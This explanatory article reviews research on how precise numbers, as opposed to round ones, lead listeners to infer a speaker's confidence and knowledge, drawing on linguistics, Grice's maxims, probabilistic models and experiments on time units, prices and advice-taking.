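# How precise numbers signal confidence and expertise, and what this means for AI forecasts

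## What makes a number precise, and what can it signal?

Two forecasters estimate the chance that a bill will become law this year. One says 40 percent and the other says 37. Few decisions would change because of a three-point difference, yet listeners tend to think the second forecaster is more confident and better informed. Psychologists, linguists and marketing researchers have found versions of this inference in trivia answers, price estimates and used-car negotiations. The tendency has exceptions. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, a paper on how forecasters win trust, says that a precise probability may signal expertise, but only if the listener thinks the precision is warranted. Whether the forecaster who says 37 actually knows more is a separate empirical question.

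### Round and precise numbers

*Numerical Feedback Roundness Affects the Choice of the Self vs. Others*, a paper on how people react to their own scores, uses the simplest definition: a round number ends in more zeros and a precise number in fewer or none. For example, 5,000 is round and 4,983 is precise. Counting zeros is a little crude, because most people would call 75 rounder than 74 even though neither ends in a zero. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) treat roundness as a matter of degree in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*. A number is rounder if it is a single-digit multiple of 10, 20, 25 or 50, or of one of those with zeros added, and it can qualify in more than one way. Forty is four tens and two twenties, 75 is three 25s, and 37 does not qualify. Roundness also depends on custom. On a clock, 15 and 30 are round because an hour has 60 minutes.

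The significant figures of a number are the digits that carry information about its size, excluding zeros that only hold a place. Both 0.38 and 37 have two, and 320.5 has four. The numeral 40 is ambiguous because it has one significant figure if the speaker rounded to the nearest ten and two if she meant 40 rather than 39 or 41.

Granularity is the fineness of the unit or step in which someone states a quantity. "52 weeks" and "1 year" cover almost the same stretch of time at different granularities. *Natural language of uncertainty* (Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues, 2015), a study of words such as "about" and "nearly", repeats an older example from linguistics, that "about a dozen" sounds looser than "about 12" even though the quantity is identical. The linguist Manfred Krifka similarly explains that 40 is ambiguous because it belongs to both a coarse scale (35, 40, 45, 50) and a fine one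 (39, 40, 41, 42). A listener can therefore tell that the speaker is using a fine scale on hearing 37, but not on hearing 40.

The implied interval is the range of true values that a listener infers from a single figure. Scientists and engineers have a convention for it, which Ferson and colleagues write out. A figure *x* stands for *x* ± 0.5 × 10^(−*d*), where *d* is the decimal place of the last significant digit (0 for units, 1 for tenths, −1 for tens). The interval therefore extends half a step either side of *x*, and the same rule works for steps of five.

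| Figure | Step the speaker works in | Implied interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | tens | 35 to 45 |
| 40 percent | fives | 37.5 to 42.5 |
| 37 percent | ones | 36.5 to 37.5 |
| 37.0 percent | tenths | 36.95 to 37.05 |

The table includes steps of five because people tend to estimate probabilities in multiples of 0.05 or 0.10, as *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a paper on errors in probability judgment, observes. If the first forecaster rounds to the nearest ten, her 40 covers a range ten times as wide as her colleague's 37, and the two may not disagree. If she rounds to the nearest five, 37 falls just outside her range, because she would have rounded 37 to 35.

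The convention can express uncertainty only coarsely, because digits come in tens, units and tenths with nothing in between. Ferson and colleagues point out that no single number can express an uncertainty of 10 to 16, or even one of 14.8 to 15.6. A forecaster whose range is 25 to 50 percent can't convey it with one figure either. Some scientists also depart from the convention and would read 2.31 as 2.30 to 2.32, twice the usual width.

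It is also unclear whether ordinary listeners hear round numbers as intervals. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, compared round and precise numerals in four experiments. Participants recognized that speakers can use round numerals more loosely, but still interpreted them as exact. So "40 means 35 to 45" better describes how speakers may use "40" than how listeners understand it. The experiments used counts, and some linguists hold that people treat measurements more loosely than counts. A probability is not obviously either, so the result may not carry over. Even if it does, knowing that speakers can use round numbers loosely could still affect what listeners think of the speaker, which is the subject of most research on precise numbers.

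### Precision, accuracy and confidence

Precision is how finely someone states a figure, accuracy is how close the figure is to the truth, and confidence is how sure the speaker feels. People regularly confuse the three, partly because they often go together in everyday life.

A precise number need not be accurate. Suppose two people estimate the height of Mont Blanc, which is a little over 4,800 metres. One says 4,213 metres and the other says 5,000. The first answer is more precise, but it is off by about 600 metres, while the second is off by less than 200. Under the half-step rule, 5,000 with one significant figure covers 4,500 to 5,500, which includes the true height, while 4,213 covers a range only one metre wide, which does not. As Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist who has run experiments on precision, says in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, "it's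 easier to be wrong, the more specific you are."

The example doesn't show how confident either person was. The one who said 4,213 may have misremembered a textbook with total conviction, or may have been guessing and thought an odd number looked better. The listener has only the digits to go on. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, an account of Oppenheimer's research, warns that the effect concerns how confident a speaker seems, which is not a measure of expertise. But Welsh, Navarro and Begg, who study how to get estimates from people who are unsure, found that accuracy, precision and stated confidence rise together, and that the number of significant figures holds some information beyond what people say when asked how confident they are.

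Probabilities add a further complication because they already express uncertainty. A 37 percent chance that a bill will pass means it is more likely to fail, but doesn't show how firmly the forecaster holds to 37. If she based the figure on 300 similar bills, of which 111 passed, learning of ten more that all passed would raise it only to 39 percent. A second forecaster who also said 37 percent, but on a hunch, might jump to 60 after hearing about those ten bills, because that equally precise figure rested on far less evidence.

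A contributor to *Confidence confusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes the dilemma this creates for an honest forecaster whose best estimate is 31.5 percent, give or take a few points. Saying 31.5 misleads most audiences about her confidence, but saying 30 misleads them about her best estimate. The contributor thinks "31.5% ± 2.5%" is fine for a technical audience but doubts that there is usually a way to avoid the problem with other people.

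Listeners can tell an unsure speaker from an uncertain event when the wording helps them. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* covers 11 studies in which 4,806 participants made forecasts after receiving advice. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a numerical probability or a range of outcomes. Advisers can apparently admit that an outcome is uncertain without seeming ignorant if they express the uncertainty in one of these forms.

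### Anchoring, and how the research came together

Much of the evidence on precise numbers comes from experiments on anchoring. An anchor is a number that someone encounters before making an estimate or an offer, and anchoring is the tendency for the result to shift toward that number. The oldest explanation is that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. In the best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel stop at a number and then estimated an unrelated percentage. *Anchoring bias*, by the marketing company Mailchimp, reports that the median estimate was about 25 percent among people who had seen a 10 and 45 percent among those who had seen a 65.

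*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pools 2,601 effect sizes from many studies and puts the effect of anchoring at 0.825 standard deviations. That is large for psychology, and it stays large after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the effect varies widely between studies, and it shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number. The famous wheel is therefore an example of the kind of case where anchoring is least dependable. An asking price is different because it comes from a person who may know what the thing is worth, and the precision of the price can affect how much that person seems to know.

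The idea that wording reveals what a speaker knows predates these experiments on precision. In 1975 the philosopher H. P. Grice described the norms of cooperative conversation, one of which is that speakers avoid saying things for which they lack evidence. Separately, in research on prices and anchors, Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy found in 2008 that people adjust less from a precise anchor than from a round one. In 2012, Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz connected precision to Grice's work, using his logic to explain why people trust an estimate less when it comes in coarser units. *Precise offers are potent anchors* (2013), by Mason, Lee and colleagues, extended the research to negotiation, where the parties do not fully trust each other. In 2014, Oppenheimer, Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and Ashley Angulo published experiments without bargaining, in which participants judged how confident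 a stranger was from the digits in an answer.

### Round numbers as the default

A number like 37 stands out because people don't usually quote figures to the last digit. Before running their experiments, Mason and colleagues reviewed 356 opening offers that executives and business students had made in class negotiations over goods worth from $100 to $100 million. Of these offers, 48 percent had one significant digit, as in $500, 49 percent had two, as in $9,200, and none was exact to the dollar.

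Sellers with their own money at stake use round numbers much as people do in class exercises, where they might be less careful. Mason and colleagues also collected 1,511 asking prices for homes in four American cities from Zillow. Among homes listed between $100,000 and $999,999, 71 percent of prices ended in at least three zeros. Above a million dollars, the share was 98 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of all sellers gave a price to the dollar.

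People favor round numbers across English as a whole. Woodin and colleagues counted more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a collection of spoken and written British English from the late twentieth century. The number 100 appears 14,819 times, compared with 881 times for 99 and 429 times for 101. The gap is wider for larger numbers, with one million appearing 4,778 times and 999,999 appearing 13 times. Some of the numbers in such a count are years or page numbers, which people don't round. Woodin and Winter later sorted 3,600 uses of numbers in American English by hand. The Cognitive Science Society's *How we use numbers* reports that round numbers dominate only where the number gives a quantity, and more so as the quantity grows.

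Rounding is partly a habit of expression, separate from what people believe. Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna (2022), in *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, asked people in Japan to estimate quantities such as the number of dots in a picture shown for five seconds. Some typed a number between 0 and 1,000, and others marked a point on a line. Those who typed gave a multiple of 100 on an average of 5.5 of the nine questions, while those who used the line did so on about one or fewer. In a second experiment, with eleven general-knowledge questions, the averages were 6.5 and less than 1.5. Neither format was clearly more accurate. People who used the line gave extra digits because of where they placed their marks, not because they knew more than those who typed round numbers.

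People round even when they have the exact figure. *Psychological AI*, an article on the uses of simple rules, notes that people asked for the time tend to answer to the nearest five or fifteen minutes even though their digital watch shows the minute. A round number is therefore weak evidence of ignorance.

People also round probabilities. Only 21 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 are multiples of five, yet people's estimates cluster on those. Anyone might say 40%, with or without a careful model. If a forecaster says 37%, a listener may well suppose that she had a reason for passing over 35% and 40%, which are easier to say and remember.

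## Why do listeners infer knowledge from a precise number?

Listeners can assume that a forecaster had a reason for saying 37 only because they expect people to talk in certain ways. Grice thought that people in conversation assume the others are cooperating. Under his four maxims, a cooperative speaker should say only what they know to be true (quality), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what is relevant (relation), and be easy to understand (manner).

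Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, apply all four of Grice's maxims to quantities. Speakers should give as many digits as the listener can use (quantity), but none that they can't vouch for (quality) or that serve no purpose (relation and manner). In their example, a friend is driving over from another city. If she says she will arrive in two hours and takes two and a half, nobody feels misled. If she had said 115 minutes, people would wonder what had happened to her once she was half an hour late.

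### From the maxims to the speaker's knowledge

The maxims let a listener reason from a number back to the person who said it. For the forecaster who says 37 percent, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. She is cooperative, so she is no more exact than her knowledge allows.
2. She said 37, although 40 is easier to say and would have served most purposes.
3. She therefore thinks that the difference between 37 and 40 is real and worth mentioning.
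4. She would think so only if she had information fine enough to tell 37 from 40.
5. So she probably has that information.

Step 4 is the weakest because cooperative speakers say only what they believe they know, and some believe they know more than they do. The maxims alone let the listener infer only that the forecaster is confident. To infer that she is knowledgeable, the listener must also assume that she judges her own knowledge reasonably well.

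Linguists more often study this kind of reasoning in cases where nobody doubts the speaker's knowledge. If someone says that some EU member states are monarchies, listeners infer that not all of them are, because a cooperative speaker who knew that all were would have said so. Cummins, Sauerland and Solt (2012) point out in *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions* that listeners can draw this conclusion only if they presume the speaker knows the facts. When listeners hear a precise number, they use the same expectations about cooperation to infer what the speaker knows instead of presuming it.

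Speakers seem to behave roughly as the maxims require. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, cite earlier research showing that people are more likely to use fine-grained expressions when they are confident. Speakers also adjust their precision to what the listener needs. Katzir and Ariel describe an experiment in which people who knew the exact time of a car accident rounded it more often when telling a neighbor than when giving a statement to the police.

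Listeners will give up some accuracy for exactness. In a 1995 experiment that Zhang and Schwarz recount, participants compared two estimates of a quantity whose true value was $22.5 billion. Eighty percent preferred "$18–$20 billion", which excludes the true value, to "$20–40 billion", which includes it.

People also apply Grice's maxims to writing. Zhang and Schwarz argue that people rely on the maxims more in writing than in conversation, because a reader can't ask the author how exact a figure is meant to be and has to guess from the wording.

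### Why round number words sound approximate

The inference from 37 depends on what the speaker could have said instead. Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* starts with a road sign near Zurich airport that warns drivers of a stop sign in 103 metres. Visitors find it ridiculously precise, but nobody would remark on a sign that said 100 metres. Krifka wanted to explain why people take "100 metres" more loosely, without simply declaring that round numbers are approximate.

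In 2002 he assumed that people generally prefer short expressions and approximate meanings. He later dropped the second assumption. If someone offers to sell a car for one thousand euros, a buyer can't pay less on the grounds that people generally prefer approximate meanings. His newer account relies only on a preference for simple expressions and the requirement that statements be true.

Suppose a speaker reports a whole number between 1 and 100, and the listener doesn't know whether she is being exact or approximating to within about 10%. She says "thirty-eight". If she were approximating, "thirty-seven", "thirty-nine" or "forty" would have meant practically the same thing, and she would have picked "forty" because it is the shortest. She didn't, so the listener infers that she means exactly 38.

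Now suppose she says "forty". An exact speaker says this only when her number is 40, but an approximate speaker says it for any number from 36 to 44. If every number is equally likely, an approximate speaker says "forty" about nine times as often as an exact one, so the listener can infer that she is probably approximating. Context can reverse this inference, as when a pupil answers "forty" in an arithmetic lesson and means exactly 40.

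Word length explains only part of this, because "forty-five minutes" is longer than "forty minutes" but sounds more approximate. Krifka attributes this to the scales people use for time. Forty-five is a point on a scale of quarter hours, where it stands for anything from 38 to 52 minutes. Forty appears only on finer scales, so a listener who hears it knows the speaker is using steps of five minutes or less. Similarly, "twenty-four hours" sounds more approximate than "twenty-three hours" because it is the length of a day.

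Language also affects which numbers are easy to use. The Danish word for 50 derives from a phrase meaning roughly "half-third times twenty", while the words for 40 and 60 are simpler. When Krifka counted number words on Danish web pages in 2005, he found 15,500 uses of 50, against 26,800 of 40 and 36,400 of 60. Norwegian has an ordinary decimal word for 50, and there 50 was the most common of the three, with 81,200 uses. Danes presumably encounter groups of fifty things as often as Norwegians do, so the difference probably comes from the words.

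Katzir and Ariel found that people read round numerals as exact, which is evidence against Krifka's account of listeners but not against his account of speakers. Ariel expects exact readings on theoretical grounds. A word such as "nice" can also mean "fairly nice" because no similar word is firmly established for that meaning, but the numbers near 20 have their own numerals, such as 19 and 21. Katzir and Ariel also cite a 2018 study in which participants stated the range that a number conveyed. About 80 percent of the answers were exact, for both round and precise numbers, but Katzir and Ariel caution that the study's materials were not described in enough detail to assess it properly.

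Sassoon and Zevakhina's *Granularity Shifting* reports results that fall between the two positions. They gave 156 people short texts. In one, Nick thinks there are 100 balloons in the sky and his mother thinks there are 99. In others, Nick has the precise number and his mother the round one. Participants rated whether Nick would agree with his mother, from 1 (certainly not) to 7 (certainly yes). With numbers around 100, agreement averaged 5.0 when Nick started from the round number and 4.1 when he started from the precise one, and the gap was similar around 10 and 1,000. Participants therefore thought someone who started from 100 could accept 99 more easily than someone who started from 99 could accept 100. But the ratings were mostly near the middle of the scale, so participants hardly regarded 99 as confirming 100.

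### A probabilistic model of the listener

Krifka's listener chooses between an exact and an approximate reading by elimination. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014) put similar reasoning into a model in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, which gives a probability for every interpretation. The model has three layers. The first is an imaginary listener who takes every number literally. The second is a speaker who chooses words by predicting how that listener will interpret them. The third is the listener the model is meant to explain, who hears the words and infers what the speaker probably meant.

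Their full model also covers exaggeration, as when someone says that a kettle cost $10,000 to convey that it was expensive. Without that part, the speaker's choice is

S(*u* | *s*, *g*) ∝ L(*g*(*s*) | *u*) × e^(−C(*u*))

where *s* is the true price, *u* is what she says, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Her goal, *g*, is either to convey the exact price or to convey it to the nearest ten. L is the probability that the literal listener ends up with the right answer for that goal. C is the cost of saying the number, which is higher for a precise number because it takes more effort. The listener then weighs each possible price by how likely it was to begin with and by how likely the speaker was to choose those words:

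P(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × Σ P(*g*) × S(*u* | *s*, *g*)

The sum runs over the speaker's possible goals, because the listener doesn't know which one she has.

In a simplified version of the model, the price is equally likely to be $50 or $51, and the speaker is equally likely to want to be exact or approximate. An exact speaker always gives the true price. An approximate speaker can say either number but prefers the one that takes less effort. With the effort values that Kao and colleagues settled on (1 for a round number and 3.4 for a precise one), the approximate speaker says "50" about 92 percent of the time, whatever the true price. A listener who hears "50" should therefore be 68 percent sure that the price was exactly $50, while one who hears "51" should be 93 percent sure that it was exactly $51. Both figures would be 75 percent if the two numbers took the same effort to say, so in this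 model a precise number sounds exact because speakers avoid it unless they need it.

Kao and colleagues tested the full model on 120 people, who read about someone buying a kettle, a watch or a laptop. A friend asks whether it was expensive, and the buyer names a price. Participants rated how likely the item was to have cost each of ten amounts. As the model predicts, they were more inclined to take the price as exact when it was a precise number. The model's probabilities and the participants' ratings had a correlation of 0.968.

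That correlation is weaker evidence for the model's treatment of round numbers than it seems, because it covers every combination of stated and actual price, including wild exaggerations, which account for much of the variation. Kao and colleagues also tuned two of the model's settings to the same data, including the extra cost of precise numbers, and report that the overall fit hardly changes across cost ratios from 1.1 to 3.7. The failure of an equal-cost version to reproduce the difference between round and precise numbers is better evidence.

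### A worked example with informed and uninformed speakers

In Kao and colleagues' model, the listener assumes the speaker knows the price and infers what she wants to convey. The same method works when the listener is unsure whether she knows it. As an example with invented rates, suppose half of 200 speakers are informed. Informed speakers give a precise figure 60 percent of the time, and uninformed speakers 10 percent of the time.

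| | Give a precise figure | Give a round figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 informed speakers | 60 | 40 |
| 100 uninformed speakers | 10 | 90 |

Of the 200 speakers, 70 give a precise figure, and 60 of those are informed. By Bayes' rule, hearing a precise figure therefore raises the chance that the speaker is informed from 50 percent to 60/70, or 86 percent. Of the 130 who give a round figure, 40 are informed, so a round figure lowers the chance to 31 percent. A precise figure changes the listener's view more than a round one does because informed speakers often round too.

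The strength of the signal depends on how often uninformed speakers give precise figures. Suppose they notice that precision impresses people and start giving precise figures half the time. Precise figures then come from 60 informed speakers and 50 uninformed ones, so the chance that a speaker who gives one is informed falls from 86 percent to 55, barely above the listener's starting estimate. The informed speakers' figures lose most of their value as evidence, even though those speakers behave as before. If both groups gave precise figures equally often, hearing one wouldn't change the listener's estimate.

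Uninformed speakers can give a precise number without trying to impress anyone. Krifka (2007), in *Approximation as Strategic Communication*, recalls a road sign in an American national park that gave the distance to Eagle Pass as 7 miles and, in brackets, 11.265 kilometers. Whoever made the sign probably knew the distance only to about the nearest mile. The extra digits came from converting miles to kilometers.

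The inference also depends on the listener's initial opinion of the speaker. If only 10 speakers in 100 are informed, then at the original rates, 6 informed speakers and 9 uninformed ones give a precise figure. Hearing one raises the chance that the speaker is informed from 10 percent to 40, but she is still more likely to be uninformed. So a listener who doubts that the speaker knows the subject can still learn something from a precise figure, unless he also has strong enough doubts that she uses digits honestly.

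### Testing the inference with units of time

To test whether people reason this way, Zhang and Schwarz gave them time estimates in different units. In study 1A, they approached 267 people on the University of Michigan campus and asked them to imagine that their car needed complicated repairs. The dealership's estimate was "30 days", "31 days" or "1 month". Participants then gave the fewest and the most days they thought they might have to wait. The gap between the two averaged 20.6 days for "30 days", 20.3 for "31 days" and 24.8 for "1 month".

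People took an estimate in days to be closer to the truth than one in months, but the roundness of the number made no difference. The windows for 30 and 31 were practically the same, even though 31 is less round. The result is therefore about the granularity of the unit, and doesn't show that listeners would treat 37 differently from 40.

In study 1B, 90 marketing students read that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks". Each received a calendar with the start and expected finish marked, so they could not misjudge how long the stated duration was. They circled the earliest and latest dates on which the work might be finished. The table compares the ranges between these dates with those the half-step convention would give.

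| Announced duration | Window under the half-step convention | Average window the students gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 365 days | 140 days |
| 12 months | about 30 days | 105 days |
| 52 weeks | 7 days | 84 days |

The students' windows narrowed as the units got smaller, but by far less than the convention implies. Going from years to weeks makes the conventional window about 52 times narrower, while theirs narrowed by two-fifths. They evidently combined the unit with their existing belief that building projects finish late. The unit mainly affected how long a delay they allowed for, which was 97 days for students who read "1 year" and 52 days for those who read "52 weeks". The time they allowed for an early finish differed by only 11 days.

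If people read precision as a sign of knowledge, it should stop mattering when they doubt that the speaker could know. Zhang and Schwarz tested this in study 2, where 128 people recruited online read that a carmaker would launch a new type of car in "2 years" or "104 weeks". Half learned that the news came from the company's chief research officer, who had a reputation for good planning. The other half learned that it was a rumor from a car fans' website.

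Participants expected any delay to last 17.6 months when the research officer's announcement used years and 9.6 months when it used weeks. When the source was the website, the figures were 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also rated the chance of a launch on schedule on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the research officer's announcement 3.3 in years and 4.0 in weeks, and the website's rumor 3.4 in years and 2.8 in weeks.

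The pattern fits the prediction, but some of the evidence is weak. The gap between 4.0 and 3.3 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The unit affected ratings significantly more for the research officer than for the website, but the same test on expected delays was not significant (p = 0.08). People also expected a delay 3.6 months shorter when the rumor was stated in weeks than when it was stated in years. It is therefore safer to say that doubt about the source weakened the effect than that it removed it.

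Study 3 gave some participants reason to doubt the company's honesty. Sixty-five participants imagined that an accident at a power plant had caused a large blackout and that the company promised to restore power within "4 days" or "96 hours". Some read that the company had been on a list of the most trustworthy firms for 11 years, and the rest read that it had repeatedly falsified its financial reports over the same period. Everyone estimated the chance that power would return early (within three days) and the chance that it would return on the fourth day.

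When the company was trustworthy, the unit had a large effect on the answers. Participants given "96 hours" put the chance of an early return at 17 percent and of a return on the fourth day at 49 percent, while those given "4 days" said 43 and 26 percent. When the company was dishonest, the unit had no significant effect. Each group had only about 16 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain, but the contrast between the two companies is statistically much clearer than the one in study 2.

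When the trustworthy company said "96 hours" instead of "4 days", participants thought it more likely to restore power close to the deadline and less likely to restore it sooner. They did not think it more likely to meet the deadline, since the chances they gave for finishing close to the deadline and for finishing sooner add up to 66 percent for "96 hours" and 69 percent for "4 days".

In Study 4, 36 people estimated how long the batteries of two GPS devices would really last. They guessed 89 minutes for a battery advertised as lasting "up to 2 hours" and 106 minutes for one lasting "up to 120 minutes". For a three-hour battery, they guessed 144 minutes when the description used hours and 160 when it used minutes. Another 84 people imagined renting one of the devices for a 90-minute hike on difficult ground, where they would need it the whole way. The two-hour device cost $15 and the three-hour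 device $25. When the descriptions used minutes, 57 percent chose the cheaper device, compared with 26 percent when they used hours. The first group's guesses suggest a reason, since a "2 hours" battery that lasted 89 minutes would die just before the end of the hike.

### What the experiments rule out

A rival explanation is that people respond to the size of the number and neglect the unit. Zhang and Schwarz cite independent evidence that this sometimes happens: shoppers comparing dishwashers give more weight to a longer warranty when the choice is between 84 and 108 months than when it is between 7 and 9 years, though the periods are the same. If this explanation is right, larger numbers should lead to larger estimates. The battery results fit that prediction, since people expected the "120 minutes" battery to last longer than the "2 hours" one. The hikers' choice fits too, because a margin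 of 30 minutes may look bigger than a margin of half an hour.

The other studies don't fit this explanation. In study 1, larger numbers went with narrower windows. In study 2, the 104 in "104 weeks" led people to expect a shorter delay than the 2 in "2 years". The research officer and the fan website also used identical words, as did the honest and dishonest companies, so if the digits affected people directly, the source shouldn't have mattered. The same argument counts against the suggestion that small units have an effect because they are more vivid or bring more concrete images to mind, since "96 hours" is just as vivid from a company that falsifies its accounts.

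The argument is weaker against explanations that depend on people taking the number seriously. Someone who dismisses a rumor may ignore the figure in it, and then its digits would not influence them at all. One such explanation is the scale account, on which a precise number makes people think in smaller steps. In their 2013 paper, Zhang and Schwarz accept that the scale account and the conversational explanation can both be true. A person might decide that a number is informative and only then think about the quantity on a finer scale.

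That paper extends their argument from units to precise and round numbers. It argues that a precise number carries extra weight only if a person chose to state it and the exactness is relevant to the question, and it reports that a precise price loses its advantage when a computer program calculates it. It also shows that people can draw conclusions from precision that have little to do with what the speaker knows. In a pilot study, 45 participants compared two reports of a marathon, one giving the winner's time as 2 hours 48 minutes and the other adding 2.92 seconds. Of these participants, 82 percent thought the second was more likely to convey that the runner-up had finished close behind. Both speakers could presumably have looked up the time, but the extra digits suggested that split seconds had mattered in the race.

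A forecaster who says 37% might mean that a few percentage points matter for the decision at hand. Listeners can also explain a coarse figure without assuming ignorance. Zhang and Schwarz note that customers may suspect a firm that promises delivery in "1 month" of hedging because it expects to be late and doesn't want to be held to a date. Their experiments can't separate that suspicion from a judgment about knowledge, because participants estimated dates, delays and battery lives but never rated how much the speaker knew.

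## Are people who give precise estimates trusted more?

In one study in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer had 187 undergraduates read ten questions along with other people's numerical answers, and estimate how confident each person had been. The students thought people were more confident when their answers were more precise. InvestmentNews gives "2,611 miles" and "2,600 miles" as examples of the answers, while the Association for Psychological Science gives 20.85 and 21 miles.

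In the other study, 163 paid participants played a game based on the television show *The Price Is Right*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, players gave price ranges for three objects and saw suggestions from an audience, some round, such as $60, and some precise, such as $63. When players then chose audience members to help with later prices, they more often chose people who had made precise suggestions.

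Unlike the students, who judged confidence, the players chose advisers. A player who chose the adviser who said $63 may have thought that adviser knew more about prices, or may just have liked her confidence. Neither InvestmentNews nor the Association for Psychological Science says how strong the preference was, so their accounts are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

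Using prices may also exaggerate how much trust people gain by being precise. An object in a shop has an exact price, so a player who hears $63 can suppose that the speaker has seen the tag. Forecasts differ because nobody can look up the true chance that a bill will pass.

### Competence and likeability

Beltrama, Solt and Burnett (2022), in *Context, precision, and social perception*, asked about ten traits and compared three ways of giving a number. A speaker could say a trip takes "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" or "about fifty minutes". Including "about fifty" is useful because, unlike a plain "fifty", it can't mean exactly fifty.

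In Beltrama and colleagues' first experiment, participants read short scenes and rated the person who gave the numbers on seven-point scales. The researchers kept answers from the 155 participants who passed comprehension checks. In the second experiment, 810 people each saw one cartoon conversation in which a character said how long a journey used to take and how long it takes now. The ratings fell into three groups, labeled in the table as competence (intelligent, articulate, confident, trustworthy), warmth (friendly, likable, cool, laid-back) and pedantry (pedantic, uptight).

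| Average rating | "Forty-nine minutes" | "Fifty minutes" | "About fifty minutes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, experiment 1 | 5.01 | 4.96 | 4.84 |
| Competence, experiment 2 | 5.16 | 5.06 | 4.90 |
| Warmth, experiment 1 | 4.37 | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| Warmth, experiment 2 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 4.84 |
| Pedantry, experiment 1 | 4.37 | 4.19 | 4.10 |
| Pedantry, experiment 2 | 3.85 | 3.59 | 3.49 |

Precise speakers seemed more competent than speakers who said "about". The gap in the second experiment was modest, at roughly 0.3 standard deviations. But precise speakers did not seem significantly more competent overall in either experiment than speakers who gave a plain round number, which is the more relevant comparison for a forecaster deciding between "37 percent" and "40 percent".

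In both experiments, participants also found precise speakers less warm than speakers who said "about", and more pedantic than both those speakers and speakers who gave a plain round number. In the second experiment, precise speakers also seemed less warm than those who gave a plain round number, though the size of this difference is unclear. The averages differ by 0.45 points, but the test statistic that Beltrama and colleagues report for this comparison would fit a gap closer to 0.2.

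Beltrama and colleagues offer two explanations for the competence ratings. A plain round number may be neutral, so that saying "about" lowers a speaker's rating but giving exact digits doesn't raise it. Alternatively, precision may raise the rating, and round numbers may get the same benefit because they might be exact. Katzir and Ariel's finding that people usually read round numerals as exact fits the second explanation better. Beltrama and colleagues suggest testing the two explanations by blurring out the number, which would show how people rate a speaker when they have no digits to go on.

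They also wrote their scenes so that the speaker could plausibly know the exact figure, which may have left listeners little to learn from her precision. Someone who takes the same train every day knows how long it takes, whether she says 49 or 50 minutes. In a trivia quiz or a price game, some people know the answer and others are guessing, so a precise number could help listeners tell them apart. That might explain why players of the price game preferred precise advisers. But it doesn't explain why, in an earlier study by Beltrama, from 2018, people who described events with precise numbers seemed more intelligent and articulate than people who used round ones.

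### How the setting changes the ratings

Beltrama and colleagues placed the same sentences in four settings: giving evidence for an official record, persuading someone, making small talk with a stranger, and getting to know new colleagues. They expected precision to help most where details matter and to hurt most where people want to be liked.

The first experiment partly supported this. When speakers were giving evidence, for instance in court, those who used precise numbers scored higher for competence than those who said "about" (5.13 against 4.74). Among new colleagues, the scores were nearly equal (4.93 for precise numbers and 4.95 for "about"). A plain round number also sounded more pedantic than "about" among new colleagues (4.37 against 3.98), but not when speakers were giving evidence.

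The second experiment did not reproduce these patterns. Precise numbers had a clear advantage over plain round ones only when the speaker was trying to persuade a member of a town council (5.23 against 4.98 for competence), and even there they had no clear advantage over numbers given with "about". The loss of warmth also depended on the setting. With a stranger, speakers who gave precise numbers scored 4.34 for warmth and those who gave plain round ones scored 4.78, but in court the scores were almost the same (3.88 and 3.89).

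With three groups of traits, three forms and four settings, some differences will turn up by chance, and the settings that mattered differed between the two experiments. A published forecast is probably more like testimony or persuasion than small talk. If so, the forecaster might gain a little from precision and lose less warmth than she would in small talk, but these results are too inconsistent to rely on.

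People also use their impression of a speaker to judge how precisely a number is meant. *Imprecise personae* describes an experiment in which participants heard a description such as "The price is $200" and selected a matching picture. They interpreted the number more precisely when the speaker seemed nerdy than when the speaker seemed relaxed. If a forecaster is known for careful modeling, people may therefore take her "40 percent" to mean 40 and not 37, even if she was rounding.

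### Do people follow precise advice more?

People can think well of an adviser and still stick to their own opinion. To measure how much people follow advice, researchers usually have participants make an estimate, show them someone else's, and let them revise. The weight of the advice is the share of the distance between the two estimates that the participant moves. If a participant guesses that two cities are 400 kilometers apart, hears an adviser say 500, and changes her answer to 430, she has moved 30 of the 100 kilometers, so the advice had a weight of 0.3.

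Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, derived two competing predictions from research on anchors. Either people follow advice more the more precise it is, or its influence rises with precision at first and then falls when the advice becomes very precise. The study had 195 participants, and its predictions and planned analysis were preregistered.

The results supported the first prediction, though Loschelder describes the relationship as monotone but not strongly monotone. Extra precision did not make people follow advice less, but it did not always make them follow it more. A forecaster who has moved from 40 to 37 percent might therefore gain no further influence by saying 37.2.

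Participants also followed advice more when they thought it was of higher quality, and these judgments of quality statistically accounted for the effect of precision. This is consistent with people treating precision as a sign that the adviser knows something, but it doesn't prove it, because the experiment varied how precise the advice was and not how good people thought it was. Some participants may have followed the precise figure for another reason and then rated it highly because they had followed it.

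Precision might matter differently when several people give advice. Combining estimates tends to create digits that none of the advisers used. For example, if three people say 40, 40 and 50, their average is 43.3. People tend to follow combined advice more than a single person's, and some of that extra trust could come from the digits. Bengelsdorf, Treffenstädt and Schulz-Hardt propose in a 2025 conference abstract, *Why Do We Follow Multiple Advisors' Advice More Than One Advisor's?*, that numerical precision may influence how people use advice from several advisers. The abstract describes a comparison between one adviser and three but does not give the results.

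### Probabilities in numbers and in words

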